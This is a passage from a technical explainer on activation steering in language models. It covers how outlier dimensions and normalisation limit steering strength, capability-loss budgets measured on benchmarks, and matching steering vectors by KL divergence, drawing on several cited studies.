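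Outliers can still affect the edit in two ways. First, the two sets of examples may differ in an outlier dimension, so that the edit changes the outlier too. Second, rescaling the vectors removes the protection. Raj, for example, rescaled the vectors for seven behaviours to the average of their original lengths at that layer. A vector with a larger share of its length in outlier dimensions would then be weaker in the ordinary dimensions than the others.

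### Why large edits stop having more effect

The alternative is to measure what an edit does to the output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how this effect should depend on α. It starts with a simplified model that has one vector for each context and a single matrix that turns the vector into next-token probabilities. The model has no attention or normalisation, and the paper assumes it was trained perfectly.

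In this model, steering with a difference-in-means vector changes the probability of token z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

where the sum includes every token z′ in the vocabulary. M(z) is the average log probability of z after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. The probability then changes at the rate

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄)

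where M̄ is the average of M under the current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above that average. But the average also rises, because probability keeps moving to tokens with high M. Most of the tokens that steering favours therefore rise, peak and fall again, and only those with the very highest M keep rising. This is why strong steering towards a topic can end in the repetition of a few words.

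The same formula gives the cost of a small edit. The cross-entropy loss rises by about

½ · α² · Var(M)

with the variance averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily worsens overall performance, but this depends on the assumption of perfect training. In a real model, a small edit could happen to correct an existing error.

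For large edits they have a result about actual transformers. The row that reaches the last normalisation is h + a·v + R, where R is the sum of what the later blocks add. Those blocks receive normalised inputs, so R cannot grow without limit as a increases. Dividing by a, which normalisation ignores, gives

RMSNorm(h + a·v + R) = RMSNorm(v + (h + R)/a) → RMSNorm(v)

Once the edit's norm is large enough, the model predicts the same next token regardless of the prompt, and increasing the norm further has no effect.

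Experiments on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters mostly agreed. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose in a U shape around zero strength and flattened at high strengths. The share of outputs that expressed the target concept usually followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. A curve that levels off may mean that the output has stopped depending on the prompt, so it isn't evidence that the model tolerates strong steering.

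Outliers increase the edit length at which the model's response begins to level off. In the example row, the ordinary dimensions have a norm of 64 and the whole row has a norm of 163. If the outlier's gain is close to zero, an edit of length 64 is already as large as everything else that the next block uses. But after normalisation, the edit reaches 71% of its maximum size only at length 163. Without the outlier, it would reach 71% at length 64. A model with large outliers can therefore lose the content of the prompt well before its response to the edit levels off.

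Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding the largest strength that does not make the output visibly degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that most expresses the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

### A limit on lost capability

Raj ran this kind of search in 56 cases, one for each combination of model, behaviour and direction. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour, then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A coefficient was acceptable if the model's accuracy fell by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Raj kept the acceptable coefficient with the greatest effect and tested it on new questions without further tuning.

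| Budget (points) | Cases with a nonzero edit | Edits that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, an edit had to shift the behaviour in the intended direction and stay within the budget. Across the 109 distinct edits, the probability of the intended answer shifted by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 edits still shifted the behaviour in the intended direction, so nearly all the failures came from lost accuracy.

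Part of the failure rate at the 1-point budget comes from statistical uncertainty. An edit passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its change in accuracy was within the budget. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Accuracy does not change, but the interval reaches down to a loss of 1.1 points, so the edit fails.

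The budget also limits only the losses that the tests measure. Under the 3-point budget, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work through in writing. The test used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear for 14 of the 56 edits. Steering also affected written answers differently from multiple-choice ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge model rated hallucination at 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, including the one meant to reduce it.

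### Matching edits by their effect

To compare two steering vectors fairly, one can give them equal effects instead of equal lengths. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit:

D(a) = average over prompts of Σ p₀(z) · log( p₀(z) / p_a(z) )

D is zero when the edit changes nothing. The procedure is to choose prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, set a target value for D, and adjust the edit's length a until D reaches that value. For small edits, D grows roughly with the square of a, so if the first attempt gives four times the target, halving the length is a good next guess. Matching by fluency works the same way, but uses the increase in perplexity on ordinary text instead of D.

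Outliers cannot distort this method as they distort a norm, because the measurement already includes their effect on the output. But the method takes more computation. A reference norm needs one pass over some calibration text and then works for every vector at that layer, whereas D needs a new search for each vector. Raj matched 20 random directions to each of the 109 edits, using 48 prompts. If each search took ten attempts, that would be about a million prompt runs. Some searches also fail. In Mistral 7B, 18% of the random directions never came within 10% of the target.

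Edits with equal D can affect the intended behaviour very differently, so equal D does not mean equal strength in general. In Raj's comparison, the steering vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 8 to 17 points on average, depending on the model, while the matched random directions, used as a control, shifted it by at most 1.4. This difference shows that the steering vectors do more than disturb the output.

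For example, an edit might enlarge an outlier that has almost no gain in the final normalisation, so that everything else in the row shrinks by 29%. The scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities then also shrink by 29%, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1.4. The output becomes more random but stays on the same subject. Another edit could reach the same D by making a few words on one topic more likely.

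Matching on more than one measure doesn't fully solve the problem. Aparin and Gaintseva took rows that they had already steered and turned the remaining part, w, by 0.2 radians (about 11°), which left both the norm and the cosine with v unchanged. Perplexity rose by a further 22% or so. It rose more, by 32% to 43%, when they turned w towards the directions in which activations vary most, which outliers often dominate. Those last figures come from only two runs.

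The measure used to match two methods also cannot be used to compare them. If both are tuned to the same perplexity, perplexity cannot show which one preserves fluency better, so the evidence has to come from another measure, such as accuracy on mathematics problems or ratings of the written answers.
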